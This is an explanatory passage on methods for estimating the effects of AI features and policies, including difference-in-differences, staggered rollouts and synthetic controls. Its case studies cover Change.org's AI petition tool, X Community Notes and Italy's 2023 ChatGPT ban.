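When spillovers pass only through prices, researchers can assign the setting to individuals and still estimate the effect of giving it to everyone. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) describes a method for markets with many buyers and sellers. An ordinary user-level trial estimates the direct effect at current prices. The rest of the effect depends on how far prices would move if everyone had the setting, and on how much that price change would affect people. To measure both, the platform adds small random amounts to individual buyers' and sellers' fees. These amounts average zero, so they barely disturb the market.

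Take an invented online marketplace for freelancers that tests an AI assistant for writing proposals.

1. The user-level trial shows that, at current rates, the assistant raises a freelancer's earnings by £30 a week and leads her to offer 4 more hours of work.
2. If every freelancer had it, there would be 4 surplus hours per freelancer, and hourly rates would fall.
3. The random fees show that each £1 cut in the hourly rate removes 2 surplus hours per freelancer, because clients want more hours and freelancers offer fewer. The rate would therefore fall by £2.
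4. The fees also show that each £1 cut in the rate costs a freelancer £12 a week, so the fall would cost her £24.
5. The universal effect is about £30 − £24 = £6 a week, a fifth of what the trial alone suggests.

The sum is approximate and works best when the setting changes the market only modestly. The method keeps the precision of a user-level trial and needs no clusters, but the platform must control fees and know how everyone responds to them. It also requires that no single buyer or seller can move the price, so it would not work in a town with two petrol stations. It does not capture spillovers through friendship, imitation or news.

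### When the whole country is one market

These designs all depend on separating places, people or periods. A ranking rule that shapes the national news agenda affects people in every town, including those who never open the app. At any time, the country has a single value of *g*, and each election happens once. Researchers can still randomise individuals and measure the direct effect at the current *g*, but they cannot observe the same electorate at both *g* = 0 and *g* = 1.

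Experiments on towns remain useful, but they miss any effect that crosses town boundaries. Suppose a job-search chatbot raises employment by 1 point wherever people use it, because employers fill vacancies that would otherwise stay open. Its users also win remote jobs that would have gone to people elsewhere. If researchers give the chatbot to half the country's towns, employment there rises by 2 points, 1 from filled vacancies and 1 from remote jobs. In the other towns it falls by 1 point. The experiment would show a gap of 3 points, although a national launch would raise employment by only 1 point. Varying the share of users within each town would not fix this, because people compete for remote jobs nationally.

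To estimate these effects, researchers have to compare the country with other countries or with its own past, or model how the market adjusts. A model can produce an exact answer that rests almost entirely on one assumption. In the cover-letter example, the effect of giving everyone the setting is zero because the number of jobs is assumed to be fixed. If better letters helped employers fill even one post in a hundred that would otherwise have stayed empty, the effect would be positive. A test that gave the setting to a random half of applicants in a single market could not detect the difference.

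## Use staggered rollouts

Companies often launch a setting in some countries, cities or branches before others. Outcomes in places that don't have it yet can show roughly what would have happened in the others without it. Like an experiment on whole clusters, this comparison includes spillovers within each place.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a chatbot company tightens its refusal threshold for requests that look like scams, in the north of a country in July and in the south in October. The invented figures below are monthly fraud reports per 100,000 people.

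| Region | April–June | July–September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (stricter threshold from July) | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| South (old threshold) | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| North minus south | 10 | 6 | −4 |

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected one. Fraud reports rose by 4 per 100,000 people a month in the north, where the threshold was made stricter, and by 8 in the south. The difference is 4 − 8 = −4, so the stricter threshold prevented about 4 reports per 100,000 people a month. Simpler comparisons make the threshold look harmful, because fraud in the north rose after the change and ended up 6 higher than in the south. But fraud was rising in both regions, and the north already had 10 more reports before the change.

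The subtraction removes anything that makes the north permanently different, such as an older population, and anything that raises fraud equally in both regions, such as a holiday season. The remainder is the effect of the new threshold if both regions would have changed equally under the old one, an assumption called parallel trends. Here it implies that the north would have gone from 50 to 58 under the old threshold, which nobody can observe.

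The parallel trends assumption fails if something else changes in only one region, for example if the northern police make fraud easier to report in July. It also fails, because of regression to the mean, if the company chose the north because fraud there had just spiked. The assumption depends on the units too. Fraud in the south rose by 20%, and if fraud in the north would also have risen by 20%, it would have reached 60 reports, so the threshold prevented 6 reports instead of 4. An analyst should decide in advance whether she expects equal changes in numbers or in percentages, then check whether her conclusion holds under the other choice.

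### What flat lines before the change prove

An event-study plot shows the same calculation period by period. The analyst picks a reference period, usually the last one before the change, and plots how much the gap between the groups in each period differs from the gap in the reference period. In the fraud example, the plot might show these values.

| | April | May | June | July | August | September |
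|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap compared with June | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The values before July stay close to zero, so the regions were moving together. The effect then grows over three months, which an average of −4 would not show.

Flat lines before a change are good evidence against some explanations. If fraud in the north had already been falling relative to the south, the early values would slope downwards. But flat lines don't establish parallel trends, which is an assumption about what would have happened afterwards without the change. A new reporting website that opened in July would bias the estimate even though the early values were flat.

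Flat lines can also hide a slow drift. Suppose each monthly value has a confidence interval of ±2, and the gap is shrinking by half a point a month for unrelated reasons. April would show +1 and May +0.5, and neither could be distinguished from zero. The drift would account for −1.5 of September's −6 and a quarter of the average effect over the three months. Analysts can calculate how large a drift would have to be to overturn the result.

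The opposite mistake is to reject a good design because of one odd estimate. With three independent estimates from before the change, there is a 14% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero by luck (1 − 0.95³). Analysts therefore test the early estimates together.

### The error when groups adopt at different dates

With more than two groups, a rollout often has several launch dates. For years, researchers analysed such data with two-way fixed effects, a single regression that gives each group and each period its own average level and estimates one number for the effect of the setting. This works if the effect appears at once and stays the same size. If the effect grows over time, the regression can misestimate it.

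Suppose an early group gets a setting in period 2 and a late group gets it in period 3. Without the setting, both would have scored 0 throughout, so every point in the table is an effect of the setting.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From period 1 to period 2, the early group gains 1 and the late group gains nothing, so difference-in-differences correctly gives +1. From period 2 to period 3, the late group gains 1 when it gets the setting, while the early group gains 2 because its effect is still growing. Using the early group as the comparison gives 1 − 2 = −1, although the true effect on the late group is +1.

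The single regression averages these two comparisons, +1 and −1, and estimates an effect of zero, although the true effects are 1, 3 and 1. If the early group had benefited more and scored 5 in period 3, the estimate would have been even further off, at −1. An effect that fades produces the opposite error, because the early group's decline makes the late group's gain look too large.

The remedy is never to use a group that already has the setting as a comparison. The best-known method is that of Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They estimate a separate effect for each group in each period, the "group-time average treatment effect". Take *g* as the period when a group gets the setting and *t* as the period of interest:

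effect(*g*, *t*) = (group's change from *g* − 1 to *t*) − (comparison group's change from *g* − 1 to *t*)

The comparison group contains only places that do not have the setting in period *t*. If the example also had a third group that never gets the setting and scores 0, 0, 0, the method would correctly estimate an effect of 1 for the early group in period 2, 3 for the early group in period 3, and 1 for the late group in period 3. The analyst can average these effects by time since launch, which gives 1 in the first period and 3 in the second, and plot the result as an event study.

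Without the third group, we cannot estimate the effect on the late group in period 3, because no group is left to compare it with. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) recommends dropping periods with no usable comparison group.

Callaway and Sant'Anna allow two kinds of comparison group. One contains only places that never get the setting, and the other also includes places that have not got it yet. The second uses more data and may be fairer if the places that never adopt are unusual. But it gives wrong estimates if places change their behaviour in anticipation of their own launch. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the basic formula assumes no place does this.

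Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham (2021) fixed the same problem in event-study plots. They showed that when effects differ between launch groups, the ordinary regression can mix effects from after the launch into the values plotted before it. The plot may then show diverging trends before the launch when the trends are parallel, or hide a real divergence. Their method estimates a separate event study for each launch group, compares it only with groups without the setting, and averages the results in proportion to the groups' sizes.

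### An AI writing tool for petitions

Change.org, the largest petition site, added an AI tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. It fully launched the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada at the beginning of October, but in Australia only in late December. Two employees told researchers that internal logistics caused the delay. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the eleven weeks in between as a natural experiment. A natural experiment is a change that was not made for research and that altered who had a setting for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

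The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and based the main analysis on about 362,000 in English from the four countries. The results are intention-to-treat effects, meaning they measure the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Australians could still use ChatGPT, so the comparison was with a site without its own AI tool, not with having no AI at all. In the last of the eleven weeks, the researchers' classifier labelled 67.9% of petitions in the launch countries as AI-written, against 27.7% in Australia.

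The table gives the effects on petitions in the launch countries. It shows two confidence intervals because the researchers calculated the uncertainty in two ways, by month and by country.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Effect | Interval by month | Interval by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 | 39 to 68 |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
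| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 | – |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 | −8.3 to 3.3 |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | excludes zero | −11.6 to 0.9 |

Petitions became 49% longer and 23% more alike. To measure similarity, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then compared every pair of petitions from the same country and week. Graduate students who rated a sample of petitions gave those from after the launch higher marks for writing and persuasiveness. But the petitions didn't attract more comments or signatures.

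The evidence that the tool changed the writing is very strong. Before the tool, the four countries had followed similar trends, and a placebo test with a pretend launch in October 2022 found no effect. Fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the word "implement" before the tool, and 4–5% did afterwards. The jump came in October in the three launch countries and around December in Australia, when the tool launched there, so an unrelated cause would have had to act at both times.

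The finding about comments and signatures is less certain, partly because Australia is the only main control country. It produced only about 200 of the petitions each week, so chance alone gives its eleven-week comment rate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Anything else that happened only in Australia that autumn would also look like an effect of the tool. On 14 October, for example, the country held a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, which could have changed what people petitioned about and how readily they signed. Corpus and colleagues got similar results with a synthetic control, a weighted average that also drew on New Zealand and India. They had left those two countries out of the main analysis because their earlier trends did not match.

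The analysis covers 279,131 petitions, but they come from only four countries, which also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the uncertainty. Calculating the uncertainty by month allows for shocks that hit all four countries at once. Calculating it by country allows for one country drifting away from the others, which is the greater danger here, but this method needs far more than four countries to be reliable. The fall in signatures is clearly significant by month but not by country. Corpus and colleagues treat the results by country as a check, and they are right to claim only that outcomes did not improve.

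The study also leaves out the 26 weeks before the full launch. From April to September 2023, Change.org tested versions of the tool on some users in the launch countries, and the period was dropped because the researchers did not know which users or how many. The comparison therefore jumps from March to October, and it depends on the trends staying parallel across half a year in which general chatbots were spreading quickly.

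The choice of baseline also affects how large the decline looks. In the event-study plot, the share of petitions with a comment is about 5 percentage points lower in most weeks after the launch, twice the overall estimate. The plot compares each week with the single week before testing began, while the overall estimate uses all 65 earlier weeks. In that one week, the share was probably unusually high in the launch countries relative to Australia.

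A second analysis followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Among those who got the tool between their first and second, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, and the researchers link this to the tool. But second petitions also did worse among people who never had the tool. In the published model, the extra decline for those who gained it is 0.09 log-odds, with a standard error of 0.12, so it could easily be zero.

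Together, these results rule out a large improvement. If the true effect lies inside the wider interval, the tool raised the share of petitions with a comment by at most about 3 points, from 35%. It may also have had no effect or done slight harm. One comment and ten signatures are low thresholds, and reaching them doesn't show that the tool helped any campaign achieve its aim. Only 1.4% of the collected petitions were ever declared victories.

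Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may have improved the prose without adding substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and shared them less. Another possible explanation is that petitions compete for the same signers, so better writing may help one petition without helping them all, as with the AI-written cover letters. Consistent with this, the persuasiveness ratings were a good predictor of comments before the launch and a much weaker one afterwards.

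### Community Notes

On X, volunteers can write a note correcting a misleading post, and an algorithm decides whether the public sees it. The algorithm estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's general leniency and how much from a match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. The note's score is what remains, and X displays the note if the score reaches 0.40. Notes therefore appear when people who usually disagree find them helpful. From January 2021, X showed notes only to participants in a pilot. It extended them to all American users on 6 October 2022 and to users worldwide on 11 December 2022.

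*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), named after the system's original title, reports the company's own experiment. People who saw notes on posts were significantly less likely to repost or like them than people who did not see the notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) puts that reduction at 25–34%.

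That is a direct effect on individual decisions, and the effect on a post's total spread may be quite different. Suppose each repost leads to 0.9 further reposts on average. One repost then grows into a chain of 10 (1 / (1 − 0.9)). If a note cuts the 0.9 by 30%, to 0.63, the chain shrinks to 2.7, a fall of 73%. This holds only if the note is there from the beginning, which is rare.

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 individual posts for which somebody had proposed a note in spring 2023. They compared each of the 6,757 posts on which X displayed a note with a synthetic control built from posts whose notes never appeared. Relative to the controls, reposts fell by 46.1% after the note appeared, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the reposts would otherwise have come after the time the note appeared (0.461 × 0.25 ≈ 0.116).

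*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used difference-in-differences on a larger set of posts from October 2022 to June 2024. It matched each post that got a note with a similar post that did not, and assigned the post without a note an imaginary display time. Reposts fell by 62.0% in the hours after display. The event-study estimates were flat for the four hours before the note, then showed a fall of 38.6% in the first hour and 68.2% by the twelfth. But half of the displayed notes took more than 18 hours to appear, and posts with notes had on average received half the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

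The flat values and the sharp drop are good evidence that the notes caused the fall, but they do not fully exclude another explanation. Raters may agree that a note is helpful just when news reports are debunking the same story. Those reports would also discourage people from sharing the post, but would not affect a matched post about another subject.

The third kind of study tested whether launching the feature reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared posts whose notes the algorithm rated helpful with posts whose notes it did not, before and after the launches. In the pilot, ordinary users saw neither kind of note. After the American launch, retweets of the first group fell by 35.5% relative to the second, which seems to show that the notes worked.

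The researchers then ran a placebo test, replacing the first group with posts that contributors had marked as *not* misleading, which never carried a public note. Retweets of these posts fell by 39.5%. Notes cannot have caused that fall, so something else was changing on X in the autumn of 2022, or in the kinds of post that contributors chose to check. The researchers found no significant effect when they directly compared the posts with helpful notes to the posts marked as not misleading.

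These findings are compatible because people share a post less once it carries a note, but the note usually arrives after most of the sharing is over. X also displayed notes on only 17% of the posts with proposed notes in the spring 2023 data. If those posts were as popular as the rest, an 11.6% cut in their reposts would lower total reposts across all posts with proposed notes by about 2%. The reduction would be somewhat larger if noted posts were more popular, as they were in the larger dataset.

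The rollout study was also too imprecise to detect such an effect. The published coefficient from its direct comparison corresponds to a 17% fall in retweets, but the 95% interval runs from a 41% fall to a 17% rise, so it is compatible with an 11.6% fall. The study also covered the feature's earliest months, when notes had less influence. In the larger dataset, notes cut later reposts by about 25% in the first month after the American launch and by about 70% by mid-2024. The rollout study shows that a simple analysis of the launch would have credited notes with a fall they did not cause, but it does not show that notes have no effect.

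Compared with other posts, those that receive notes also come more often from verified accounts with many followers, so every comparison depends on its control group. After the worldwide launch, the number of contributors rose more than 24-fold, and the kinds of posts they checked changed too. Engagement with checked posts fell at that point, but there was no drop among authors whose posts had received notes both before and after the launch.

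A note can reduce the spread of a post without changing how its author posts afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. An account must post something before it can get a note, so posting rises just before the note for everyone. To allow for this, the researchers compared noted accounts with accounts whose notes never appeared, again using imaginary display times. After a first note, the number of posts changed by −0.1% (interval −2.7% to 2.6%), and the number of misleading posts did not change significantly either. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material wrote 10.2% more posts afterwards (3.6% to 17.2%). The researchers examined 14 characteristics,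 and this increase remained significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

Their data also contain a false alarm of the kind described above. In a version of the analysis that included accounts with further notes, one of the three weekly values before the note was significantly below zero, at −3.8%. A joint test of all three was not significant, and they reasonably kept the design.

### When there are few groups

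The usual formulas for uncertainty assume many groups. With few groups, they tend to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, especially if only one or two groups have the setting or lack it.

One remedy is to reassign the real adoption dates among the groups at random many times and, as with the shuffled refusal rates, count how often the result is as extreme as the real one. The method needs enough groups. On Change.org there were only four ways to choose which country went last, so even the most extreme result would occur in one arrangement out of four, and no result could have passed the usual 5% test. With one late country among twenty, the smallest possible share is exactly 5%.

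The second remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates data in which the setting does nothing.

1. Fit the model on the assumption that the effect is zero, and record how far each observation lies from the model's prediction.
2. For each group, toss a coin. On tails, reverse the sign of all that group's deviations together, which keeps whatever its members have in common.
3. Add the deviations back to the predictions and estimate the effect in these artificial data.
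4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the artificial result is as extreme as the real one, measured in standard errors.

With eight groups, coin tosses can produce only 256 different datasets (2⁸). Researchers therefore often replace each group's coin toss with a random draw from six multipliers, called Webb weights, which allows about 1.7 million (6⁸).

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) used both remedies in *When Less Is More*, a study of a Chinese medical-device company. The company had required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month or face a fine. In July 2025, headquarters sent the branches a memo lowering the target to 100. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule, while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, 8 switched between August and December, and 15 kept the old target all year.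 The target is a rule about using an AI system, but researchers could test a change to the system itself in the same way.

The lower target cut queries by 28.7 per employee a month, or about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales rose by about 7% among sales staff.

The switch dates are unusually trustworthy because employees' behaviour confirms them. Many employees stopped as soon as they reached the target, so each branch had a cluster of people at 200 queries, which moved to 100 when the branch switched. Employees in the other branches kept aiming for 200, which suggests that news of the change did not spread much.

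The ordinary regression could have contained the error described above, since branches switched at different times. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Sun and Abraham's method and found similar effects of −31.4 queries and +8% sales. The error was probably small here because most of the switching happened in one month and 15 branches never switched.

They then shuffled the adoption dates 1,000 times. The shuffled estimates centred on zero, and the real estimates for queries and sales lay far outside the range of most of them. They had sales data for only eight branches, so the sales estimate needed the most care. The wild cluster bootstrap gave an interval from 1% to 14%, and leaving out each branch in turn made little difference to the estimate.

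Neither remedy can correct for a branch's reasons for switching. Shuffling treats the switch dates as random, but they depended on how local managers read a memo. Managers who switched early may also run better sales teams. Before the change, employees in the branches that later switched sent an average of 88 queries a month, against 67 in those that never did. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 42 branches, a real difference of that size could easily fail a significance test. The flat event-study values before the switch are better evidence that the comparison is valid, because a permanent difference between branches does not bias difference-in-differences.

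Another option is the jackknife, which re-estimates the effect with each group left out in turn and calculates the uncertainty from how much the estimates vary. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Hansen (2025) that this method does not understate the variance on average, however few groups have the setting. With very few groups, an interval that reflects the actual uncertainty may be very wide.

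### Planning a rollout that researchers can evaluate

A company that already plans to launch in stages can learn far more from the launch with little extra effort, mainly by choosing the order at random instead of starting where it expects the most success. Random order also justifies the shuffling test, because the company assigned the launch dates by chance.

Suppose a company has 24 regions and launches a new ranking rule in six of them each quarter.

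| Quarter | Regions with the rule | Regions still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 |

The company can follow the first six regions for three quarters, the next six for two quarters and the third six for one. No comparison regions remain in the fourth quarter, so the last six regions serve only as a comparison group. There are about 2.3 trillion ways to allocate the regions to the four waves, compared with only four ways to choose the last country on Change.org. If the regions differ greatly in size, the company can first sort them into sets of four similar regions and assign one region from each set to each wave.

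The gap between waves has to be long enough for the outcome to respond. Sales may respond within a month, but margins at German petrol stations took about a year to respond to pricing software. With quarterly waves, such a slow effect would only begin to appear after the rule had launched in the last region. The company could then delay the final wave, or leave a few regions without the rule until it has measured the outcome. Regions should also have little contact with one another, for the same reason as clusters in an experiment.

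The company should avoid launching anything else on the same dates, and keep a log of which users had which version, including users in early tests. A log from Change.org would have let researchers use the 26 weeks they had to discard. The company should start measuring the outcome in every region well before the first launch, ideally by a year or more, so that analysts can see whether it moves together across regions and adjust for seasonal changes. If the company publishes the launch dates and the planned analysis beforehand, outsiders can check that it did not choose the dates or the outcome after seeing the results.

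## Build a synthetic control when one place or group is affected

In a staged launch, the places still waiting for the setting serve as the comparison. Often, though, a setting changes in just one place. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in spring 2023, and no other EU country did the same. No single country resembles Italy closely enough to show what would have happened without the ban, but a weighted average of several might. A synthetic control is an average of unaffected places ("donors"), weighted so that it tracks the affected place before the change.

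### Choosing the weights

The analyst gives each donor a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to one. She chooses the weights that bring the donors' weighted average closest to the affected place before the change, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps. She then keeps the same weights after the change, and any gap that opens is the estimated effect.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 (after the change) |
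|---|---|---|---|
| Affected place | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Synthetic control (⅔ A + ⅓ B) | 10 | 12 | 13 |

Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B exactly matches the affected place's earlier scores of 10 and 12 and predicts 13 for period 3. The affected place scored 16 in that period, so the estimated effect is 3.

Difference-in-differences would also give 3 here, because both donors rose by 1 in period 3. Suppose B had jumped to 20. Difference-in-differences with equally weighted donors would compare the affected place's rise of 4 with an average rise of 2.5 and estimate an effect of 1.5. The synthetic control would predict 14 and estimate 2, because it counts A twice as heavily as B. The weights matter when places respond differently to the same events, because the parallel-trends assumption then fails. A weighted average that has tracked a place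 through several recessions probably reacts to recessions much as that place does.

### When the match is poor or too easy

If the affected place had scored 20 and 22 before the change, no average of A and B could match it, because none can exceed 14 and 16. The closest match would be B alone, which is 6 points too low, so most of any gap after the change would have existed before it. London has far more homicides than any other British city, so no average of other cities' totals could match its total, though an average of their rates per head might match its rate.

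A perfect match can also mislead. If there were another donor, C, that scored 10, 12 and 15, C alone would match the affected place perfectly before the change and predict 15 after it, which gives an effect of 1 instead of 3. Any mixture of C with the earlier synthetic control would also fit perfectly, so the two periods before the change cannot show which estimate is right. This problem, called overfitting, is more likely with more donors and fewer periods. An analyst can guard against it by using a long history and a small set of plausible donors. She can also choose the weights using only the early part of the history and check whether they predict the rest.

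Two variants relax the requirement for an exact match. The generalised synthetic control, which Yiqing Xu proposed in 2017, uses the donors to estimate the shocks that all places share, then uses the affected place's history to estimate how strongly it responds to each. It can also handle several affected places at once. Synthetic difference-in-differences looks for donors that move in step with the affected place, even at a different level. A place that scored 20, 22 and 26 always stood 10 above the synthetic control in the table before the change, so the method predicts 23 and estimates an effect of 3. It also gives weights to the earlier periods, favouring those most like the period after the change. With ω for the donors' weights and λ for the periods' weights, the estimate is

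effect = (affected after − Σ λ × affected before) − Σ ω × (donor after − Σ λ × donor before)

Ordinary difference-in-differences gives equal weight to every comparison unit and to every period before the change. An ordinary synthetic control fits the unit weights ω and sets every period weight λ to zero, so it compares only the levels after the change.

### Pretending that each donor changed

The standard test for one affected place resembles shuffling adoption dates. The analyst pretends that the change happened to each donor in turn, builds a synthetic control for that donor from the other donors, and records the gap between the two. If the change had no effect, the gap for the affected place should look like the gaps for the donors.

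Some donors are hard to match, so their gaps are large both before and after the change. Analysts therefore divide each place's average squared gap after the change by its average squared gap before it. If the affected place's gaps are typically 0.5 before and 3 after, its ratio is 36 (9 / 0.25). A donor with gaps of 2 before and 4 after has a ratio of 4, even though its later gap is larger. The p-value is the share of all places, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as large as the affected place's.

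With 19 donors there are 20 places, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 5%. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) surveyed published studies and found one that had 42 pretend changes for Singapore but only 8 for Indonesia, so the Indonesian p-value could never fall below 1 in 9, however large the effect. Several other studies used the test with fewer than five donors, or fewer than five periods before or after the change.

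The test also assumes that the affected place could have been any member of the group. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023) states this as a symmetry condition on the places in the test. Suppose the affected place is a tourist island and the donors are inland regions. If air fares rise sharply after the change, the island will have the largest ratio whether or not the setting had any effect.

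### Donors that the change also affected

When Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people shopped across the border, according to *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025). An analyst who used those areas as donors would overstate the fall caused by the tax. A spillover in the same direction as the effect makes the estimated effect too small. In the worked example, suppose 1.5 of donor A's 11 points in period 3 had spread from the affected place. Without that spillover, A would have scored 9.5, the synthetic control would have predicted 12, and the estimated effect would have been 4 instead of 3.

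Synthetic control can make bias from spillovers worse, because it favours the places most like the affected one, and these are often its neighbours. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) reports a simulated case in which the donors with the largest spillovers received the heaviest weights. Dropping donors that may be affected helps only if enough good ones remain, and the dropped donors may be the ones needed for a close match.

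Analysts can also screen the donors. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) uses data from before the change to predict each donor's outcomes after it, and excludes donors whose actual outcomes differ from the prediction. It then calculates how far off the final estimate could be if this screening dropped a valid donor or kept an invalid one.

*The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps the affected donors and corrects for the spillover. If *x* is the effect on the affected place and *y* is the spillover on donor A, the ordinary gap of 3 equals *x* − ⅔*y*. The analyst also builds a synthetic control for A. If that control gives a quarter of its weight to the affected place and shows a gap of 0.5, then *y* − ¼*x* = 0.5. Solving the two equations gives *x* = 4 and *y* = 1.5. The correction works only if the analyst knows which donors the change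 reached.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the Italian data protection authority cited privacy concerns, and restored it on 28 April. Several research teams have used those four weeks to measure the value of access to ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. That figure is for one measure, the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation published a finished version of some software that day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4% (95% interval about 0.2 to 2.2 points). Three other measures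 showed no significant change among these users, and none of the four did among other users. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

The evidence that people evaded the ban is clearer. Kreitmeir and Raschky built a generalised synthetic control for Italy from other EU countries. They looked at searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches were 52 points above the synthetic control on a 100-point scale, and the gap averaged 21 points over the week. Overall use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 10%.

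The authors replaced this paper a year later with a larger study, and another team has studied the ban over a longer period.

| | Comparison countries | Period | Output of all Italian developers | Output of less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after | Half as many releases among users with an affiliation | Not comparable |
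| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant change | About 10% more likely to be active in the first two days |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | 6.4% lower during the ban | 15.2% lower during the ban |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users. Less experienced developers did more work during the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. They suggest this was because the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners were slow to notice.

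In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the reverse among 88,022 users. Output fell during the ban, most among the newest quarter of users, and afterwards returned to normal for users as a whole. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how many projects and changes each user contributed. The two teams also used different cutoffs between new and experienced users. The longer period does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell 8.7% in the first week alone.

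All three studies used difference-in-differences to estimate effects on output and treated each user as a separate piece of evidence, although only one country had a ban. Anything else that affected Italian developers that month would look like an effect of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found that after ChatGPT returned, Italian developers reviewed code, reported problems and joined discussions 9.6% more than before the ban, relative to the other countries. They suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for such work, but Italians had the same access before the ban, so some other difference between the countries is at least as likely an explanation. Repeating the analysis as if each of the other 26 EU countries in turn had banned ChatGPT would show how often gaps of this size arise without a ban. The smallest possible p-value would be 1 in 27.

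### Why a leaky ban understates the effect of access

The studies estimate the effect of the ban, which is smaller than the effect of losing access if some people got around the ban. If a quarter of the developers who relied on ChatGPT did so, a measured fall of 6.4% would have been about 8.5% with no evasion (6.4 / 0.75). Nobody knows the true share, but many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers, which would have limited evasion.

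This correction assumes that the ban did not affect the work of people who evaded it. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that output fell briefly because people spent time finding a way around the ban. If so, the fall in the first days reflects the disruption as well as the loss of ChatGPT, and the estimate could be too high.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by studying only the first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN. But Italian searches for VPNs were highest on the first working day, so there may have been a lot of evasion that week. Their test for substitution is better. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, still worked in Italy but fully supported only some programming languages. Output fell by a similar amount in projects using fully supported languages and in those using other languages, so developers probably did not switch to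 Copilot in large numbers.

Shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of a paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues. Lost output cannot explain so large a fall. A company worth 15 years of profits would lose only 0.6% of its value if it lost an entire month's profit. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, or something else may have hit these companies. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that trading also became more expensive, as the gap between buying and selling prices widened. It adds that the loss of information was worst for companies with few foreign investors, because foreign investors could still use ChatGPT.

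### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

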